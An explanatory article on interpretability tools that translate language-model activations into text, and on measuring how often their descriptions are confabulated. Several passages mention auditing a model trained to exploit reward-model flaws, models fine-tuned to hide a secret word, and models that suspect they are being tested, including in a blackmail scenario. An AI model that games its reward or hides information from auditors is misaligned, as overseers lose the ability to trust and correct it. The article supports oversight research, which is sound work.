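# Detecting when a text description of a language model's activations is likely confabulated

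## How activations are turned into text, and why the text can be false

A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations. Several recent tools from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, translate these activations into sentences. Each tool is itself a language model. It takes in activations from the model under study and writes, for instance, that the model has already chosen the rhyme "rabbit", or that the prompt looks like a safety test. Auditors use these sentences to find things that the model's visible output does not show.

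The sentences read well whether or not they are true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of one such tool, shows a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that does not contain it. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but cannot check a claim about the model's internal reasoning that way. Researchers therefore want numerical warning signs, computed for each description, so that readers know when to distrust it.

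### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is several thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. Each activation is identified by its layer and token position, so a 20-token sentence in a 40-layer model produces 800 activations. The activation at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, but it often carries information about what comes next because the model is trained to predict the next token.

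The target model is the model under study. A decoder is any model that takes activations as input and writes text about them. That text is called a description, and it can be a free summary or an answer to a question. Most current work uses one of two kinds of decoder.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended an earlier method called LatentQA, building their oracles from copies of the target models. The user runs the target model on some text, copies one or more activations, and writes the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, a placeholder character for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

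As the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds each copied activation to the oracle's own hidden state at the matching placeholder, in layer 1:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \frac{\|x\|}{\|v\|}\,v$$

Here $x$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, $v$ is the activation from the target model, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The fraction rescales $v$ to the length of $x$ without changing its direction, so two activations that point the same way give the oracle the same input even if their lengths differ. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector because replacing the oracle's state, as LatentQA did, made activation lengths grow 100,000-fold during training. The oracle processes the sum like any other hidden state from layer 1 onward and writes its answer token by token.

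Copies without further training do badly at this. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers:

- 600,000 examples of nearby-token prediction, in which the oracle receives activations and must write the tokens that came just before or just after them. Half of the text is web text and half is chat.
- 336,000 yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, on matters such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true.
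- 64,000 questions about system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model (to talk like a pirate, say).

The training activations come from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. The choice of layer affects the results somewhat. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single-layer scores came from 62% depth, and that using five neighbouring layers together gave better scores still. Training takes only about ten hours on one high-end GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters.

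### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models trained together. The verbalizer takes one activation, which replaces a placeholder in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens without being given a question. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off at the layer under study, reads only that description and outputs an activation. The closer this output is to the original activation, the better the description is rated.

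Write $h$ for the original activation, $z$ for the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ for the reconstruction. The loss that training tries to reduce is the average squared distance between original and reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

On its own this number is hard to interpret, so researchers compare it with the error of a lazy strategy that ignores the description and always outputs the average activation $\bar{h}$. The comparison gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

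$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2\right]}$$

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean, and reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.2, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. An FVE of 1 means the reconstructions are perfect, and an FVE of 0 means they are no better than always guessing the mean. FVE is averaged over a whole body of text, so a high FVE does not guarantee a good reconstruction from a particular description.

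The loss doesn't require the text to be readable English, let alone true. In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the text in some runs become garbled while the FVE rose, so they begin with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets cut off at random points and lists the features that a language model "must be 'thinking about'" when it predicts what follows. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

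The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several candidate descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and the candidates with the smallest reconstruction errors get the highest reward. This trains the verbalizer to write text like the candidates that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its warm-start wording. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extends the design to cover several layers and token positions at once.

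### Where the false claims come from

Both kinds of decoder always produce text. The verbalizer's prompt requires four or five snippets whatever the activation holds, and Karvonen and colleagues write that their oracle, which was not trained to express uncertainty, often answers even when its confidence is low. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that the answer also comes without any measure of that confidence. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a target model arithmetic problems and asked an oracle which number the model was about to output. The oracle replied "the number 10" when the true answer was −8369, and again when it was 138.

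The decoder may even learn to guess from its training data. Bauer and colleagues argue that many of the system-prompt questions ask for details that are hard to recover from the activations. When the detail is missing, a decoder can still lower its training loss by giving the most likely answer. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, the question is "What is the assistant's tone?" and the answer is "Formal and professional". That is a decent guess about almost any assistant, and the loss is the same whether the decoder guessed the answer or read it from the activations.

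A decoder can also produce text from its own knowledge and inferences rather than from the activations. Anthropic's summary of the oracle work gives a hypothetical example in which a target model has registered several facts about a user but has not concluded from them that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target model's. Jakkli and colleagues found a more direct case when they studied Chinese models that give false answers on censored topics. Their oracle, built from the same family of models, already had the censored facts in its weights, and its answers without activations were comparable to or better than its answers with them.

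The question can also shape an oracle's answer, since asking why an assistant did something strongly hints at the form the answer should take. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an oracle that, on a query about bypassing electronic locks, offered a rationale about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) attributes the problem to using the same model to read the activation and answer the question. It proposes using one model to turn the activation into text without seeing any question, and another to answer from that text alone.

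NLAs avoid this problem because the verbalizer's prompt never changes, but their reward creates a different one. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward favours any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is supported. In one of the paper's source texts, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then calls him Tracy Ellzell. These names are all false, but the description still conveys that the passage is about a performer's real name and that the surname sounds something like "Grizzell". A reconstructor can plausibly use that information, but a human reader who takes the names literally will be misinformed.

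The essay *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which experimenters told Claude to fill the warm-start summaries with false statements and then ran the usual reinforcement learning. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, while nearly all its claims remained false. One possible explanation, according to the essay, is that a few true details account for most of the score. Claude almost always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, even when told to write nonsense, and an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary still reached 0.67. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes the result as a sign that a reconstruction objective does not weed out false claims, but cautions that a language model judged the claims and nobody had checked its judgments.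 *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues on logical grounds that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, which is possible even if the description is false.

Some evidence suggests, though, that training should favor true claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than losing a false one. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their runs, and it rose in Lek and colleagues' reruns on three open models. It is still unclear whether the problem is inherent in reconstruction. Lek and colleagues slowed the growth of unsupported claims by changing the reward, and Bazzani and Mossing also report fewer false claims with their extensions.

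### Confabulation, vagueness and text inversion

A confabulation is a specific claim that the evidence does not support, stated as if the decoder had read it from the activation. Jakkli and colleagues gave their target model a puzzle about ice cubes melting in a frying pan and asked the oracle whether the model was considering alternatives. The oracle said yes and gave the example "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens", although there are no hens in the puzzle.

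Evaluators mostly compare claims with the source text. Lek and colleagues sort them into supported, contradicted and unsupported. This check is sensible, but it covers only part of what a description may be about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description at that point already mentioned a rabbit, though the text so far did not. The experimenters then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with a few related words, and turned both versions back into activations. When they steered the target model along the difference between the two, it changed its rhyme about half the time. So a claim that the text doesn't support can still be right about the model.

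A description can also be so vague that it could hardly be wrong. Jakkli and colleagues' oracle also answered "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any mathematics problem. Vagueness can make a decoder's accuracy overstate its usefulness. But when an oracle makes more specific claims, a judge has more to mark as false, as Bauer and colleagues found with their own training changes.

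In text inversion, the decoder bases its answer on the words it recovers from near the activation and reads nothing else from the model's state. Suppose the target model has just written "modular arithmetic" and is about to retract a step. An oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic may only have recovered the phrase. Its answer may well be true, but it is poor evidence about the model's state, because anyone could have got it by reading the transcript. Oracles are prone to text inversion because six in ten of their training examples ask for nearby tokens. NLAs do it in part. Their descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the context, though the length limit prevents them from copying a long context in full.

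### Outside the range is one thing, wrong is another

A decoder's validated range is the set of layers, token positions, kinds of text, target models and questions on which someone has measured its accuracy, even if the accuracy was low. This range can differ from the range of the training data, since researchers often test a decoder on material unlike anything in its training.

A description can be right or wrong whether it comes from inside or outside this range. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text of the kind it had trained on and measured how often its claims about the text were true. For a passage about Korean history, the claim that it belonged among Joseon dynasty historical records was true, but the claim that it referred to a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" was false. Both claims concern familiar material, well inside the range.

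For the outside, consider the secret-word experiment of Karvonen and colleagues. They took target models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and asked an oracle for the word. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, never on a fine-tuned one, and until somebody ran the test these models lay outside its validated range as well. It named the right word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Roughly one answer in five was right, then, and the rest were wrong. (The test itself brought these models inside the validated range, with a rather low accuracy attached.)

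A range check compares an activation with those on which the decoder's accuracy was measured. If the activation falls outside their range, that accuracy may not carry over. But the two Joseon claims concern the same passage. If both come from one description, they share one activation, and no score computed from that activation alone can separate the true claim from the false one. The causes of false claims described above, such as a decoder that cannot abstain or a reward that does not depend on truth, can also produce errors on ordinary activations. A range check therefore misses errors made inside the range, and it also flags correct descriptions of activations outside it.

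### Four measures on ten descriptions

To judge any warning, researchers need descriptions whose correctness they already know. The ten below are invented, in order of the decoder's confidence.

| Description | Confidence | Validated range | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | inside | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | outside | yes |
| 3 | 0.85 | inside | no |
| 4 | 0.80 | inside | yes |
| 5 | 0.75 | inside | yes |
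| 6 | 0.70 | inside | yes |
| 7 | 0.65 | outside | no |
| 8 | 0.60 | inside | no |
| 9 | 0.55 | outside | yes |
| 10 | 0.50 | outside | no |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct description scores as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, six correct and four wrong descriptions make 24 pairs. If the correct description has the higher confidence in 18 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. A score unrelated to correctness would get 0.5.

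Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. It is usually computed in groups. Descriptions 1 to 5 have an average confidence of 0.85 and 80% are correct, a gap of 0.05. Descriptions 6 to 10 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 40% are correct, a gap of 0.20. The calibration error is the mean of the two gaps, 0.125. It can change even when the AUROC doesn't. Halving every confidence in the table raises the calibration error to about 0.24, but the AUROC stays the same because the order of the descriptions does not change.

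Precision is the share of kept descriptions that are correct, and coverage is the share of all descriptions that are kept. If nothing is flagged, precision is 60% and coverage is 100%. Flagging every description with a confidence below 0.75 leaves five, four of them correct, so precision is 80% and coverage is 50%. The range check, which flags every description outside the range, leaves six, four of them correct, so precision is 67% and coverage is 60%. It removes two of the four errors but also two correct descriptions.

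Results from real decoders show why one measure is not enough. On a yes/no test for sycophancy (whether a model had changed its answer to please the user), Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle defaulted to "No", which gave it an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. But its internal preference for "Yes" over "No" tended to be higher when "Yes" was the true answer, with an AUROC of 0.83. This AUROC compares true-yes cases with true-no cases, whereas the table compares correct descriptions with wrong ones, but the arithmetic is the same. On the secret-word task, they sampled ten answers per item and kept an item only if at least eight agreed. This raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% but reduced coverage to 19.4%, leaving about four in five items without an answer.

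## How often descriptions are false, and how this is measured

The ten invented descriptions above came labelled as correct or incorrect, but for real decoders somebody has to produce those labels. This is easy for an activation oracle that answers yes/no questions. For example, if an experimenter asks whether a film review is positive, the dataset containing the review also contains the answer. An NLA writes a description instead of answering a question, and that description can contain a dozen claims on different matters, some true and some false. A single label for the whole description would give very little information, so researchers label each claim separately.

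### Checking a description claim by claim

Lek and colleagues adapted their procedure from methods for fact-checking long machine-written texts. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acts as the judge. It reads the description next to the source text, which stops at the token whose activation the NLA described. It splits the description into atomic claims (statements that can each be true or false on their own) and gives each claim one of four verdicts:

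- Supported, if the text states the claim or the claim reasonably follows from it.
- Contradicted, if the text is incompatible with the claim.
- Unsupported, if the text gives no evidence either way.
- Not assessed, if the claim predicts what comes next in the text or concerns the target model's hidden computation.

The judge has to quote the exact words of the source behind every "supported" or "contradicted", so a careless verdict is easier to catch.

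Assertion risk is the share of assessed claims that the judge marked contradicted or unsupported. If $S$, $C$ and $U$ are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unsupported claims,

$$\text{assertion risk} = \frac{C + U}{S + C + U}$$

Confabulated token coverage is the share of a description's tokens that fall inside contradicted or unsupported claims. A token that belongs to two such claims counts once.

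In an invented example, the source text is "The bakery on Mill Street opened in 1987 and still sells rye bread on Fridays. Its owner", and the description reads "A passage about a bakery. The bakery opened in 1978 and won a national prize. A name should come next."

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The passage is about a bakery | supported |
| The bakery opened in 1978 | contradicted |
| The bakery won a national prize | unsupported |
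| A name comes next | not assessed |

Two of the three assessed claims fail, so the assertion risk is 67%. The failed claims take up the whole second sentence, which is 10 of the 20 words. If each word is one token, the coverage is 50%.

Two NLAs can have similar assertion risk but very different coverage, because false claims range in length from a single name to a full line. For the target model Gemma-3-12B, Anthropic's released NLA has an assertion risk of 83.1% and coverage of 67.5%. An NLA that Lek and colleagues trained by the same recipe has an assertion risk of 77.8% and coverage of 44.2%.

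### Mostly false, and still informative

Lek and colleagues ran the check on all four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. The last column of the table comes from another test, in which the judge reads only the description, without the source text, and tries to pick the real continuation from ten options of 32 tokens each. A random guess would be right 10% of the time.

| Target model | Assertion risk | Confabulated token coverage | True continuation picked |
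|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

Even in the best case, then, about three in four assessed claims lack support, yet the judge almost always finds the right continuation.

A description with false details can still lead the judge to the right continuation, because the judge only needs enough information to rule out the other nine. A reader of the bakery description would pick a continuation about a bakery owner despite the wrong year. A false detail can even help, as the garbled versions of the name Grizzell did in the previous section. Assertion risk counts every wrong detail, whether or not it affects the choice.

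*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests the two abilities separately, using an NLA's reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better fits an activation. The NLA's own description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions from other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons against copies of itself with one claim altered to be false. The second result comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

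The second figure is harder to interpret because the experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true. The experiment used a released NLA built on Qwen2.5-7B, and Lek and colleagues found support for fewer than one in ten claims made by the NLA that Anthropic released for that model. If that rate carries over to these conversations, many of the comparisons are between two false claims, which alone would pull the result towards 50%.

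Lek and colleagues ran a harder test. They paired texts that share most of their words and asked a question whose answer differs between the two. For instance, the answer to "Who lent the book?" is Alice for "Alice lent Bob a book" and Bob for "Bob lent Alice a book". With no description, the judge gives the right answer a probability of 50%. With the right description, late in training, the geometric mean of that probability is between about 68% and 82%, depending on the target model. So the descriptions carry some detail, but much less reliably than a 96% score on continuations might suggest.

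### Themes are right more often than details

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the Opus 4.6 NLA, they had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and grade each one for truth and specificity. A claim could concern the theme of a text (it is about Joseon dynasty records), name an entity (it mentions a historical figure called Jungjong), or give a detail such as an alleged quotation. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an essay by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

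One reason may be that the details are hard to find in the activation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained probes, simple linear classifiers that each predict one property from an activation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, the probes scored about 18% on the gist of ordinary web text and about 6% on specific facts. A decoder that has learned to write specific sentences has to guess the details when the activation contains few of them.

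Dingeto concludes that the missing facts are largely absent from the activation. This may be too strong, because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible method would find, and Dingeto reports that the target model's own output layer recovers such details when predicting the next token. Averaging activations over many positions raised the score for gist to about 50%, which suggests that a single activation contains only part of the model's information about the text, even about its general subject.

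Better decoders also seem to have more trouble with detail than with gist. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* scores gist and detail separately across six families of text, and its method improves on the strongest earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points for gist and up to 9.3 for detail.

### How the starting point changes the rate

During reinforcement learning, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' runs, while assertion risk and coverage rose by up to 11 percentage points in Lek and colleagues' reruns.

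In the test with false warm-start summaries described in the previous section, Zhang and Turner also had Claude Opus 4.8 score each claim in the descriptions from 0 (false) to 1 (true). They did this at several points in the reinforcement learning, using descriptions of 1,000 texts that neither the ordinary NLA nor the one started on false summaries had seen. They call the result plausibility rather than truth, because a claim that fits the text may still misdescribe what the target model computed.

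| Warm start | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The ordinary NLA ended up about eleven times as plausible as the other, even though their reconstruction scores were nearly equal.

The first row also shows that the ordinary NLA was mostly wrong before reinforcement learning. Its verbalizer had been trained on sensible summaries, but only about a fifth of what it then wrote was plausible. Apparently it had learned the summaries' style, including their quotations and specific topics, much better than it had learned to find the content in an activation.

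Training did remove some kinds of false statement. In another run, Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer copied the sentence into every description, and fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning removed it. When Claude instead wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries, 9% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. They explain that descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence that never varies with the activation wastes space. Training can still leave in false claims that vary with the activation.

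These results all come from one fairly old 7-billion-parameter model and a fifth of the usual training data. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more true claims, although its reconstruction score is lower (an FVE of 0.61, against 0.70 for Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA). It is unclear how much of the gap in true claims comes from the size of the target model, the training data or the judge.

### Errors in the labels

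All of these studies used a language model as the judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their Haiku judge as generally reliable but sometimes wrong about a claim's category. Lek and colleagues list their reliance on automated judgments as a limitation.

When most claims are false, even a small judge error rate can make many of the "true" labels wrong. Suppose an NLA makes 100 claims, 10 of them true, and the judge mislabels 5% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. On average it labels 14 claims true, of which 9.5 are true and 4.5 are false. The estimated share of true claims is 14% instead of 10%, a small error, but about a third of the "true" labels are wrong. If the judge's mistakes are random, even a perfect warning score, which ranks every true claim above every false one, would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.84 against these labels. If the mistakes are not random,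 the measured AUROC could also be too high. For example, the judge and the warning score might both rate fluent, on-topic claims too highly, which would inflate their agreement.

Checks on judges tend to use easy cases. The judge in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* decides whether two descriptions mean the same thing. It labeled identical pairs the same 97.5% of the time and heavily corrupted pairs different every time. But it found a change of meaning in only 48% of the copies that were meant to differ in one claim. The model that rewrote them may often have failed to change the meaning, or the judge may often have missed the change. Results on the easy cases can't show which explanation is right, and most disputes over a description are about a single claim.

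Studies also differ in how they treat claims that the text neither confirms nor rules out, such as the prize in the bakery example. Lek and colleagues count such claims against the description. Zhang and Turner told their judge to skip any claim whose truth it could not determine. That instruction would probably exclude the prize, lowering the share of false claims from 67% to 50% with no change in the description. Bazzani and Mossing likewise leave out claims that their judge cannot grade as correct or incorrect.

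Published rates are therefore hard to compare, even for one target model. For Qwen2.5-7B, Lek and colleagues found support for 7.4% of claims from the released NLA and 16.3% from their own rerun. Zhang and Turner reported 7.6%, close to the first figure, but they used a different judge, different texts and a scale that allowed partial credit, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The false-claim rate can also fall because descriptions become less informative. In an early experiment, Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout reinforcement learning. The number of false claims fell, apparently because the descriptions had become vaguer. For example, one source text announces a Korean language program's event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty produced "likely university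 setting", which is hard to fault but not very informative. Bazzani and Mossing now train for 500 steps without rewarding accuracy, then reward it for the final 50 steps, and the descriptions stay nearly as specific as before.

### Missing from the text, or missing from the activation

A description is meant to be about an activation, but even a perfect judge would compare it with the source text. The planned rhyme "rabbit" was in the model but not in the text, and the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" could be a similar case. That is the Korean name of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, the court's official chronicle, and a model reading about Joseon records might well have represented it internally.

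Bazzani and Mossing show that this happens with whole classes of claims. They collected English essays by writers with nine native languages, blog posts by authors of different ages, and prose from different historical periods. They removed every document that stated or directly implied the native language, age or period in question, and used their NLA to describe a few activations from each remaining document. The target model, Qwen3-8B, then had to guess the same attribute. For almost all of the 32 ways they worded the question, it guessed better from the descriptions than from the documents themselves.

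A judge that sees only the essay might mark "the writer's first language is Thai" as unsupported, even though the corpus records confirm it. The verdict would also depend partly on the judge's skill. Claude Opus 4.8 guessed the attributes from the documents much better than Qwen3-8B did, so a strong judge could find support for the claim in the text where a weaker one found none.

The judge can also make the opposite mistake. An activation need not retain everything in the text before it, so a decoder can make a claim that the text supports but the activation does not. The decoder may have guessed, as an oracle probably does when it calls an assistant's tone formal and professional. The judge would still mark the claim as supported, and a warning that correctly flagged it as a guess would count as a false alarm.

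Dingeto avoided the need for a judge by building small artificial stories and marketplace scenes from a fixed template. The experimenter knows what went into each slot of the template and can use a probe to test whether the activation retains it. The verbalizers confidently filled in every slot. When the activation held nothing about a slot, their answers were no better than chance. When a probe could recover a slot's content 55–72% of the time, the verbalizers got it right only 15–26% of the time. Even when a probe could read a slot perfectly, their accuracy ranged from 44% to 96% across training runs. So a false claim can mean that the information was missing from the activation, or that it was present and the verbalizer failed to report it. Labels based on source text can't distinguish these cases, and nobody knows how common each is outside such toy settings.

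These studies don't label the claims that auditors care about most as true or false. Lek and colleagues' judge doesn't assess statements about hidden computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their findings cover claims about the input text, not claims about the model's thinking. The published rates don't show whether an NLA that is wrong about names is more or less reliable about intentions.

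Experiments can show whether some of these claims are true. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, except on the last question, where it marked a wrong one. They then removed the square from the last question and asked it again. If the model had first chosen the marked option and now answered correctly, the square had caused the error, but if it gave the same wrong answer both times, something else had. Researchers can then use these results to check a claim that the model was following the square, though each new kind of claim needs its own experiment.

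### The errors come from ordinary text

Decoders often go wrong even on text like their training data, so unusual inputs can't explain all of their errors. Zhang and Turner tested their NLAs on unseen samples from the same collection of web pages they had used for training, and about 92% of the ordinary NLA's claims were still implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used text resembling the training data. Lek and colleagues' rates are weaker evidence here because they come from the texts of twelve classification datasets, which may differ somewhat from web pages.

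## What counts as the range where a decoder was validated

The classification texts in Lek and colleagues' tests may have been new to the NLAs, but the NLAs had been trained on the same target models. An activation can therefore resemble a decoder's training data in some respects and not others. Accuracy can depend on the layer, token positions, kind of text, target model and question, as well as how many activations the user supplies and how strongly the software inserts them. Most of these are settings, so a user can compare them with the published ones before computing any warning score. Numerical measures of an activation's unusualness are useful mainly for finding differences that the settings don't reveal.

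### Layer

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp trained an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, on activations from layers 16, 32 and 48. They tested it on the secret-word task, using 20 copies of the model that each hid a different word. The oracle named the word 41% of the time from layer 48 activations but only 6% from layer 32. The layer 32 result was hardly better than picking one of the 20 words at random, even though the oracle had trained on that layer too.

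A sweep over every layer suggests that layer 32 was too early for this model, because the word was readable from about layer 37 to layer 58. The readable range was different in other models. On Gemma-2-9B it ran from about 24% to 50% of the depth, and accuracy fell in the second half. Reading three quarters of the way through was therefore right for this model but a poor choice for Gemma-2-9B, even though both oracles had trained at the same three relative depths.

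An oracle can work well on layers it wasn't trained on. In the Qwen3.6-27B sweep, the best layer was one the oracle hadn't trained on, at 38% compared with 35% for the best trained layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles classified texts about as well from activations at 33% and 66% depth as from the trained depths around them, but much worse from those at 0% and 10%. Two likely reasons they give for the drop are that early layers contain less of the relevant information and that activations from those layers are unlike the training examples, but their test can't separate the two.

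NLAs raise a similar problem because each one reads a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models. Descriptions from an NLA trained two thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned specific habits the model had learned. Previous work with a different method had also found the reward-model concept only at the earlier layer, so the later activations may not contain it. The auditors used each NLA only on its own layer, and the later one's descriptions may have been true even though they omitted the concept the auditors were looking for.

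The layer number is in the extraction code, and for oracles also in the prompt, so it takes a minute to check. Validation requires an accuracy measured at that layer on the same target model, so a list of training layers isn't enough. The number of examples used to measure the accuracy also matters. The sweep used only 100 samples per layer, while the main run used 6,000 samples and twenty times as many prompts, and measured 23% accuracy for the Qwen3.6-27B oracle on activations from layer 48.

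### Token positions and the number of activations

Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to retract a step in its reasoning, and graded the answers out of 5. The average grade was 1.26 when the oracle saw only the last activation, 1.54 with 5 activations, 1.94 with 20 and 2.10 with 50. The oracle had been trained on 1 to 50 activations, so accuracy can change a lot even within the training range.

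Extra activations also give the oracle more words to recover. Karvonen and colleagues used a single activation in two thirds of their classification examples because text inversion solves many of these tasks when the whole sequence is available. Text inversion could also explain part of the rise from 1.26 to 2.10. However, the oracle with 50 activations did better than Qwen3-8B did when answering from the full text, which would be odd if the oracle were only recovering that text.

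Giving a decoder more activations doesn't always improve its accuracy. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the full sequence beat a single activation on every task except the secret-word task, where the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn did better alone. For an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions, switching from the full sequence to that activation raised accuracy from 4.4% to 21.6%. They point out that an auditor without known answers has no easy way to discover which input works better.

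Token position matters for NLAs too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, they sampled 50 random tokens per transcript. In a blackmail scenario, the model sometimes wrote down its suspicion, but the descriptions revealed it less often than the text did. Even tokens next to the written remark yielded descriptions that didn't mention the suspicion. If an auditor samples a few positions and finds no sign of suspicion, that is only weak evidence that the model had none.

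A user needs the exact token indices, preferably from a log of what the code did. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp found that the original code for collecting activations from several layers took a window shifted by one position. Papers can also be unclear about the range. For the nearby-token task, the main text of *Activation Oracles* gives 1 to 20 activations, but its appendix gives 1 to 50. The range also varies between oracles with the same name. The one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained on at most five activations at a time, so 50 would be well outside its training range.

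### Kind of text

About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, such as web pages and books, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. The rates of true claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published for the Opus 4.6 NLA also come from pretraining-like text, but auditors mostly run the tool on conversations and transcripts of agents using software.

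The NLA has been checked there on one narrower ability, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested. Its descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The share was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of evaluation transcripts. These results support using the NLA to compare groups of transcripts for suspicion of testing, but they provide little evidence about whether a claim about something else, such as a user's motives, is true.

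A decoder's success rate can vary widely even within a narrow kind of text. With the layer, the prompts and the questions all fixed, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp's Qwen3-8B oracle found the word "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. On Gemma-3-27B, the oracle found "rock" more often (59%) than "moon" (47%). A user can check whether the evaluation used web text, chats, code or agent logs, and in which language. A validation record can't cover every topic, but it can include the best and worst results alongside the average.

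### Fine-tuned and steered target models

Researchers often use a decoder trained on one version of a model to describe activations from another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually train their NLAs on early snapshots of Claude models and report good transfer to other versions, but say they did not study this carefully. So a decoder's accuracy on a new version is unknown until someone measures it.

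Steering also changes the target, by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from the belief that it was being tested, using a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation. The share of transcripts in which the NLA detected suspicion moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations. This is decent evidence that the NLA still responds to one concept under mild steering, but it doesn't show what share of the NLA's claims are true, or whether the NLA still responds under stronger steering.

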